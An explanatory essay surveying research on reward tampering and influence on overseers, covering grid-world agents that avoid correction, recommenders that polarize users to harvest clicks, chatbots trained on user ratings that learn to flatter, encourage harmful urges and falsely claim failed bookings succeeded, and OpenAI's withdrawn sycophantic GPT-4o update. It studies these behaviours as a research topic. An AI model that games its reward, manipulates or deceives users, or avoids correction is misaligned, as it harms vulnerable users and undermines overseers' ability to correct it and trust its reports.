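Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because following her answer earns 10 − 1 = 9 points and following the father's earns only 1. But a child who already wanted to be either a banker or a doctor would do better by asking the father, because that avoids the lost point.

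An agent may also gain by refusing to learn. In a grid-world version, both parents would say "doctor", each step subtracts 0.1 points, and an agent that has asked nobody treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. It walks straight to the banker's money and credits itself with 4.9 points (half of 10, minus 0.1). By the standard the parents would have given, it scores −0.1, while an agent that took their answer as settled would score 0.9.

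Unriggable learning isn't always safe either. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program should try to win with that color. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it gets its reward when its own side loses. The chance that the goal is a win for white stays at one half, so the learning is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program gains by reversing the goal.

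A frozen evaluator trivially meets the stricter condition because nothing the policy does can change the reward function, but it also can't learn from new feedback. Armstrong and colleagues think any learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which would include most refreshed evaluators. Their analysis assumes an agent that knows the relevant causes and probabilities, so it shows what such an agent could gain by rigging the process, but not whether a present-day chatbot would find a way to do so.

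### Tampering with the reward function or with the user

Everitt and Hutter also show how an agent can gain by avoiding correction. In their grid world, stepping on certain tiles changes the rewards. The agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favors rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the mistake. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets the most reward by setting the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and collecting everything. This is reward-function tampering, in which an action affects later rewards by changing the later reward function.

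One possible fix is to have the agent judge every future by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from making a later reward function give higher rewards. But if the agent accounts for how a correction would change its own later behavior, it does best by avoiding the user and continuing to collect rocks. If it plans as though its reward function would never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds. These results assume, among other things, that the reward function doesn't directly affect the world.

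The example shows a gap in the frozen-evaluator argument. Suppose a planning agent uses a fixed evaluator that its developers may later replace. Persuading them not to replace it could raise the agent's total score under the current evaluator, even though no individual score depends on their opinions. The third premise therefore has to hold as far ahead as the agent plans.

Everitt and Hutter suggest that social media algorithms may already tamper with their reward process if they influence users' emotions to get more likes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, reply that the user is part of the environment, not the reward process. A recommender's reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks or likes into numbers, and no recommendation alters it. A recommendation that changes the user's interests changes how the environment will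 respond to later recommendations, so Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "transition tampering".

They illustrate the hidden part of the environment with two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob's friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to read its next article about national politics. Her interests affect what she clicks, and what she reads may affect her interests:

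recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward

The distinction matters for repairs because several remedies for reward-function tampering assume that the hidden quantity doesn't affect what happens next in the environment. That assumption can't hold for a recommender, which can learn a user's interests only if they affect the user's clicks. Rewarding predicted engagement, as Everitt and colleagues propose, could still work in theory. But a user who took up politics independently of the recommender would keep getting as few political articles as an outdated model predicted they wanted.

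On both accounts, a system can have an incentive to influence the person, because its actions can affect its reward through that person. The right label for this influence depends on how training uses the person's feedback. An annotator whose ratings determine the next evaluator is part of the process that sets the reward function, while a user whose click gives the system a fixed reward is part of the environment. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings could gain from influencing users in both ways if its developers also use those ratings to refit the evaluator.

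Kasirzadeh and Evans also define exploiting such a path. A recommender does so if, in at least one situation, it chooses differently than it would have if it had learned in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulation but hardly on a live platform.

### Whose judgement counts when people change

Influencing the overseer is a defect only if the resulting change is unwelcome, and judging that requires a standard. Most alignment methods use a fixed standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that they either adopt one set of values as a permanent target or aim at the preferences a user seems to have now.

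Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the change explicitly. At each step t, the world is in a state s_t and the person is in a cognitive state θ_t, which includes everything that affects their evaluations. The system takes an action a_t, and both states may change with probability

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

A separate reward function, R_θ, gives the score the person would assign in each cognitive state. The person can score the same event differently in different states, so designers have to decide which state's score to use.

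In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob scores the conspiracy content at −100 and the believer scores it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and that each step counts at the score Bob gives it at the time. The total after n steps of conspiracy content is then

−100 + 100 · (n − 1)

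That is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where the person can undergo one irreversible change. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

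The numbers don't show whether the change is bad. If the example used the same numbers but replaced conspiracy theories with piano lessons, the person would hate the first lesson and love all the later ones, and many people would approve of the system for persisting.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might choose:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
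|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards converting Bob over three or more steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards converting Bob even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in the person's first views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still favor unwanted influence |
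| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | May permit little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present person, for one step only | Less capable, and can still favor clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose the version, and the system may still push the person away from it |
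| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | May permit only doing nothing |

The researchers compare standard RLHF for language models to final reward, because annotators judge an answer after it has affected them. Long training against a frozen evaluator resembles initial reward. If Bob was already a believer when the developers collected his ratings, the best policy keeps him a believer and brings him back if he loses interest. Retraining may not help, because the believer would ask for more of the same.

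Optimizing initial reward can also change the views that reward is based on. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves the original Derek encourages him to write, and he becomes someone who scores every further step at −10. Under the path test, the system has no incentive to influence Derek, because his later opinion never enters the reward. Carroll and colleagues do count an incentive here, because they ask whether every optimal policy changes how the person would otherwise have developed. Under their broader definition, freezing the evaluator doesn't remove every incentive to influence people.

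Shortening the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A one-step system wouldn't convert the natural Bob, because the first step loses 100 points. But it would show clickbait that gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, while a system that plans further ahead would avoid it.

ParetoUD, the most careful approach, permits only policies that every reachable version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. The natural Bob and the believer disagree about every conspiracy video, so the system may show none. The same rule would forbid the piano lessons if the person who hated the first one never came to approve of them.

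These examples are small and invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The researchers also assumed full knowledge of what every version of a person wants and how each action would change that person. Real developers would have to estimate both from the feedback of people the system may already have changed.

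## What recommender systems show

A recommender can fail in both ways at once, by showing items that a faulty model of its users overrates and by changing what the users want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which both can be measured.

One study simulated users whose tastes shift toward whatever they expect the recommender to serve well. Users with certain tastes also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to engage. The study trained one recommender directly on these users, using reinforcement learning, and another on a model of the users learned from 7,500 recorded sessions of ten steps each. Both recommenders were trained to maximize engagement over a whole session.

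In the table, M is the engagement that the learned model predicts, and H₁ is the engagement of users whose tastes the recommender has affected. H₀ is the engagement the same items would have received if those users had kept their original tastes.

| Recommender trained on | M | H₁ | H₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated users | 5.58 | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| The learned model of them | 6.49 | 6.40 | −1.24 |

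The learned model scores the recommender trained against it higher than the other recommender, although the users engaged more with the second. This is a mild case of model error, because the model overrates the first by only 0.09 points and most of its error comes from underrating the second.

The change in the users is much larger. For both recommenders, H₁ exceeds H₀ by more than seven points. The drift in tastes that would have happened anyway doesn't explain this gap, because the items score even lower, at −1.09 and −1.83, when judged by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations.

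### Three claims that people often merge

Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where influencing users would pay, and they point out that real settings may differ. The charge that recommender systems manipulate people combines three claims:

1. Feeds affect their users' opinions, moods or tastes.
2. Training a recommender to maximize engagement over a long period rewards it for such effects.
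3. A recommender now in use has learned to produce them because they raise its reward.

A feed sorted by date can affect its readers even though nobody trained it, and training can reward an effect that a recommender never learns to produce. Simulations are useful for studying what training rewards, but they can't show how people react, because a programmer decides how the simulated users respond. Experiments with real people can show that a feed changed someone's opinion, but not why the recommender selected those posts.

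### When training rewards polarization

Carroll and colleagues also trained a short-sighted recommender, which maximized only immediate engagement. It scored 5.71 for engagement, compared with 7.49 for the one that planned ahead. Judged by users' original tastes, however, its items scored 1.99, compared with −0.08 for the other recommender's. Both recommenders moved users away from their original tastes, but the one that planned ahead moved them further.

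Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simpler simulation in which it is easier to see why influence pays. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user. Each time, it picks an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it earns a point if the user clicks. There are five types of user, with different initial chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
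|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Showing a left-wing user a right-wing article makes that user more likely to click on left-wing articles later. The chance of a click is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing users likewise become more likely to click on right-wing articles after seeing a left-wing one, and centrists don't change. The recommender doesn't receive the user's type, only the number of articles it has shown from each source and the number of clicks they got.

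Suppose the factor is always 1.1 (an invented value). Showing a strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. But it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 40% to 44%, so eight of those articles make up the loss. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would produce about 18 clicks, compared with 12 for left-wing articles throughout. A recommender that maximized only the chance of the next click would never show this user the right-wing articles.

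Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning. They avoided the deep-learning version that is more practical for large platforms, because only the simple version is guaranteed to approach the best policy. They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each type of user. With left-wing users, it went through three phases:

- **Profiling:** For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly tried centrist and left-wing articles to find out what the user liked.
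- **Polarizing:** In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, despite their low chance of a click.
- **Harvesting:** In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click.

Right-wing users got the mirror image. The same phases appeared with four new types of user that the recommender had not met in training.

This recommender exploits user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, because it would have learned to choose differently if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Showing right-wing articles to a user already known to be left-wing would then only lose clicks, so the polarizing phase would have no purpose. The centrist users offer a partial check, because the recommender could not change them and served their existing tastes.

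The definition also covers welcome influence, such as when a music service plays easy jazz to beginners so that they will enjoy harder jazz later.

A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first ten steps and then kept to the source with the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because their training repeatedly produced deliberate polarization even though other policies earned about as much reward. But the comparison is not clean, because about three of the crude recommender's ten random articles would come from the side opposed to the user, which polarizes people a little by accident.

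The main weakness of the simulation is that the researchers programmed the polarizing effect themselves. They based it on studies of social media users who became more partisan after seeing opposing views, and they call their version greatly simplified. The real effect is uncertain, and Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that field experiments of this kind have found both increases and decreases in polarization. If real users did not react as the simulated ones do, the trained recommender would have exploited an error in the simulation. It would show real users articles they didn't want, without changing their views or getting anything for it later.

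### What feeds do to people

Recent experiments with real users have found effects on political attitudes, but small ones. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned US users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. A total of 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of starting to use the algorithm as well as the effect of stopping. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed:

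| Outcome | Starting | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from starting to use the algorithm are statistically significant, and none of those from stopping are. On combined scales, starting shifted political opinions by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations and raised engagement by 0.14. It had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, one of the researchers calls the shifts in opinion small by the usual conventions, but adds that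 they appeared after only seven weeks, while many people have used such feeds for years.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between starting and stopping use of the algorithm partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who started using it began to follow conservative activists. Those who stopped using the algorithm kept following such accounts, whose posts also appear in a chronological feed.

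This may help explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable change in political attitudes. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss effects the algorithm has already had. But the platforms differ, so the X result doesn't prove that Meta's algorithms had changed anyone's attitudes.

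Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts up or down for seven days, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

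One group's exposure to these posts was reduced by 91% compared with the controls. Their feelings toward the other party were 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). In a parallel experiment, people who saw 23% more of these posts became 2.5 points colder (95% interval 0.2 to 4.8). The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports no detectable difference between supporters of the two parties.

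The posts also affected people's moods. In surveys inside the feed, each group's anger differed from its control group's by about five points out of 100, in the expected direction. A survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, so these changes were probably brief. The researchers did not test how long the change in feelings toward the other party lasted.

One week of reranking changed partisan hostility, while seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not. A difference in what the studies changed may explain this. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, while Gauthier and colleagues compared two whole feeds that differed in many ways. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also warns against generalizing from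 a heated campaign and from people whose feeds were already full of politics.

Changing the mix of viewpoints in recommendations had little effect on polarization on a video site built to resemble YouTube. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), describes three experiments with 7,851 people, on gun control and the minimum wage. Participants watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Some people were recommended mostly videos that shared the viewpoint of the last one they had watched, while others got an equal mix of both sides.

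The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but hardly changed their political attitudes. This is good evidence that a single session doesn't radicalize the average viewer, but much weaker evidence about months of viewing, since people watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania. Liu and colleagues also say that they can't rule out effects on especially susceptible groups, and that academic experiments may be too small to detect modest effects.

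### Ratings that drift toward the prediction

A change in political opinion helps a recommender only if it leads to more clicks or better ratings. The evidence that recommenders can affect ratings is more direct. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) tested whether people's ratings move toward a prediction they have been shown.

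In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers told some that a recommender system predicted they would give it 4.5 stars out of 5, and others that it predicted 1.5. Both predictions were made up. Among people who saw the prediction before the episode, those shown the high one gave an average of 3.48 stars and those shown the low one gave 2.78. People who saw no prediction gave 3.22. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap between the high and low groups shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant.

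The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new people. The researchers raised or lowered its predictions by 1.5 stars. Relative to the original predictions, people's ratings were 0.52 stars higher after a raised prediction than after a lowered one. Showing an unaltered prediction made no difference compared with showing none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star added to or taken from a prediction moved their ratings by an average of 0.35 stars in the same direction.

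A recommender looks more accurate than it is when its predictions influence people's ratings. Suppose it predicts four stars for a joke that a person would otherwise rate three. If the person sees the prediction and gives 3.35 stars, the measured error is 0.65 stars instead of a full star. Refitting the recommender to that rating would then preserve part of its mistake. In the terms used earlier, the gap between M and H has shrunk because H moved toward M.

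The experiments don't show that anyone's taste changed permanently. In the sitcom experiment, a prediction shown after the episode had about the same effect as one shown before it. The later prediction could not have changed how much people enjoyed an episode they had already watched, so it probably affected how they arrived at a rating. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), describes the prediction as an anchor for a preference that people construct when asked. It remains unknown whether the effect would carry over to later items, which would be necessary for it to count as changing the overseer. The results apply less directly to feeds that rank posts without displaying a predicted rating.

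### Whether a deployed recommender has learned to influence people

It is unclear whether influencing people's politics raises a recommender's reward. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they spent there or how often they liked and reposted things. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, against 0.52% in the control group, but in a study this small that difference could be due to chance. A platform that learns from millions of users could detect much smaller differences. The experiment was also too short to show whether people who become more hostile click more in later months.

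Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm raised engagement and shifted opinions, but this doesn't mean the shift in opinions caused the extra engagement. People may have found the algorithmic feed more entertaining and absorbed some of its politics as they read.

A feed full of political posts also doesn't show that a recommender has learned to change people. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, and they think ranking by engagement probably already amplifies hostile ones. A system that predicted only the next click could amplify them without planning to affect anyone's later behavior. A platform's owners may also choose to favor certain content. An outside experiment that measures only the effect on users can't distinguish between these explanations.

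Companies already use the training methods that worry researchers. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's adoption of reinforcement learning for recommendations, and Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta that improved real-world performance. Yet Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Sparr's 2022 thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended the work of Kasirzadeh and Evans by giving simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr states that the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that current systems could do it.

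The newer field experiments don't fill this gap, because they compare feeds rather than ways of training a recommender. A platform could run a more direct test by randomly assigning users to a recommender trained on long-term engagement or one trained only on the next click. The most informative result would resemble the polarizing phase of the simulation. The long-term recommender would keep showing some people items they seldom clicked, their tastes would then change more than the other group's, and they would click more often afterwards.

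## Chatbots trained on the ratings of their users

A trick that earns better scores from anonymous annotators has to work on annotators in general. Training on users' ratings can instead reward a chatbot for identifying users with a particular weakness from what they write, and treating them differently from everyone else.

As an invented example, suppose 2% of users would rate a reply that encourages their bad habit 9 out of 10 and an honest reply 4, while everyone else would rate the encouraging reply 2 and the honest one 8.

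| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Is honest with everyone | 7.92 |
| Encourages the 2% and is honest with the rest | 8.02 |

A chatbot that can't tell users apart gets its highest average rating by being honest, unless more than about 55% of them prefer encouragement. One that can tell them apart does best by encouraging the 2% who prefer it, although this raises its average rating by only 0.1 points. Williams and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would learn this strategy in training when so few users reward it.

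### Four simulated services

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user badly wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as gambling, theft or violence | Encourage the user |
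| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the plan |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | A user's question gives away their politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

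In each round of training, the chatbot held new conversations, and a language model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual examples labeled good or bad instead of from pairs, to make replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot started the next round, and training continued until the ratings leveled off.

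Before training, the chatbot mostly behaved well, though it gave some bad advice about risky actions and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wanted approval for taking medicine from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

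In most of these conversations, the chatbot had no chance to change the user before the rating. The exception was action advice, where a simulated user who took the harmful step had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher, so the chatbot gained by changing what the user did. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, which gave the chatbot more time to influence the user, but training became unstable and the chatbots were not significantly more harmful.

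In these runs, every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. This is unrealistic for people seeking therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. The chatbot received notes that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving appropriately with the rest. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

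The chatbot learned to target gullible users even when nothing described them as gullible. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers replaced the descriptions with an arbitrary clue: gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned from the original descriptions. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When they removed every clue from the opening message, the chatbot had to work out the user's type from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

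When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). They caution that this written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

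### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Mixing ordinary safety training into each round made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. This may be because the two kinds of data hardly conflict. A chatbot can learn good behavior from the safety examples and still make an exception for users whose ratings reward something else.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In one version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot could become consistently harmful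 by learning from borderline ones that got through.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deceptive, but this didn't help much. The question about the weather was misleading because the user didn't know that the chatbot had already tried to book and failed, though the same question can be good advice in other conversations.

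Williams and colleagues then ran the trained chatbots on three public benchmarks. One measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests one. Another measures whether the model praises a poem, argument or math solution more when the user claims to like it or have written it. The third measures how toxic the model's completions of unfinished sentences are. Training on user ratings often had no effect on the scores, even when every user had been gameable. With 2% gameable users, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved chatbots' benchmark scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer.

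The harmful habits carried over to new topics in the same setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, a chatbot trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings. The benchmarks did not detect these habits because they contain no prompts like those of a gullible person asking for permission to gamble.

### When the users are language models

No person rated any of these replies, so strictly speaking the chatbot exploited a model of a human. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model the chatbot started from. Some replies may have worked because they suited that particular model.

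The researchers concede that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that lead to higher ratings, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to measure how often it does. Since 2% of users were enough, the argument requires only that a few real people would rate replies this way. Repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real users would be expensive and might be unethical. The researchers also cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence of similar effects on real people in less sensitive tasks.

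The 2% result is the best part of this reply, because it means the argument can hold even if the simulation is much less realistic. But the researchers built the link between users' descriptions and their ratings into the simulation, and real people's profiles may predict their ratings much less reliably. Simulated users also rated every reply, which real users seldom do. If 2% of users were gameable and rated replies as rarely as users of Meta's chatbot leave hearts, about one message in 50,000 would carry a rating from one of them. A large company would still collect thousands of such ratings, though with far more noise. The study by Wen and colleagues adds less support than it did in 2024, because Chandna and colleagues later found faults in its training setup.

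Williams and colleagues also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. This fits their results, but such platforms may also attract more vulnerable people.

Researchers have only recently begun to check simulated users against real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons of their behavior as scarce. In the largest comparison here, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 language models the same 165 customer-service tasks to complete with the same AI agent. By the benchmark's automatic check, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

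The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and most models volunteered more information and complained less. The simulated customers also rated more generously. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1's scores were higher by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human the agent seemed. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

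Uniformly generous ratings would not have distorted the training that Williams and colleagues used, because adding a point to every rating doesn't change which conversations rank best and worst. Ratings that were more generous about some flaws than others would have distorted it. For example, training on GPT-5.1's ratings would do little to make a chatbot sound less robotic, although real customers minded the robotic tone. Real people may also challenge a chatbot where a simulated user would give in. For instance, a traveler who is told that a flight is booked might ask for the confirmation number.

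Zhou and colleagues had participants play ordinary airline and retail customers, so the study can't show how someone with a gambling problem would rate encouragement. It does show that simulated users' ratings need checking against people's. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one model simulating a customer to make it more realistic, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall match with people got worse.

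A simulated user can also write like a real user but give different ratings. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested simulated users against 909 conversations in which people used an assistant for math tutoring or writing documents and then rated it. Giving a model a profile of the real user brought its ratings closer to that person's, but the models whose messages most resembled the real user's did not always give the most similar ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that, on the same conversations, models trained to simulate users matched human ratings better than models that were only instructed to, whatever their size. Williams and colleagues used only instructions, so repeating their experiment with trained simulators would be more convincing.

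### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Real users' ratings have shaped chatbots too. In the live test by Han and colleagues, even a moderate weight on predicted hearts raised the rate of real hearts by 9.7%, with mild side effects. A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

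A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering reply loses 2 points on the main reward and gains 3 on user ratings. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, flattery changes the total by 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.5 points, so training discourages it. At 50%, flattery gains 0.5 points and training encourages it. The switch happens at 40%, even though the reply's score on each reward stays the same. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

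The update did well in OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, including most of those that examined behavior. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and seemed to like it. OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy, although it had research under way on related problems. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable results and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

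After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block future releases over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery that people tire of, but it could also reward a chatbot for gradually changing what satisfies them.

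The A/B test used real people, so it should have exposed the error if the ratings had risen only in a faulty model of the users. Instead, the users also favored the changes that training had made. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no figures and no comparison with a version that lacked the new reward, so readers can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The episode also doesn't confirm the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. OpenAI described a change in the model's default behavior, although it added that memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

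### How flattery affects the people who rate it

Users might like a flattering chatbot and remain unmoved by it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where a Reddit community had judged that they were in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved of their behavior or agreed with the community. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or critical. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale:

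| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, varying its supposed author | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologized or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. Participants who were told that an AI had written the reply rated the writer lower than those who were told a human had, but the reply influenced both groups equally.

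The flattery in these experiments was closer to misleading the overseer than to harmlessly pleasing them with a compliment. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, so many of them apparently did not know that it was flattering them. In the imagined conflicts, the community's verdict gives some basis for calling the chatbot's approval undeserved. The live chats had no such verdict, and some of those participants may have been right. The experiments also did not include a neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic.

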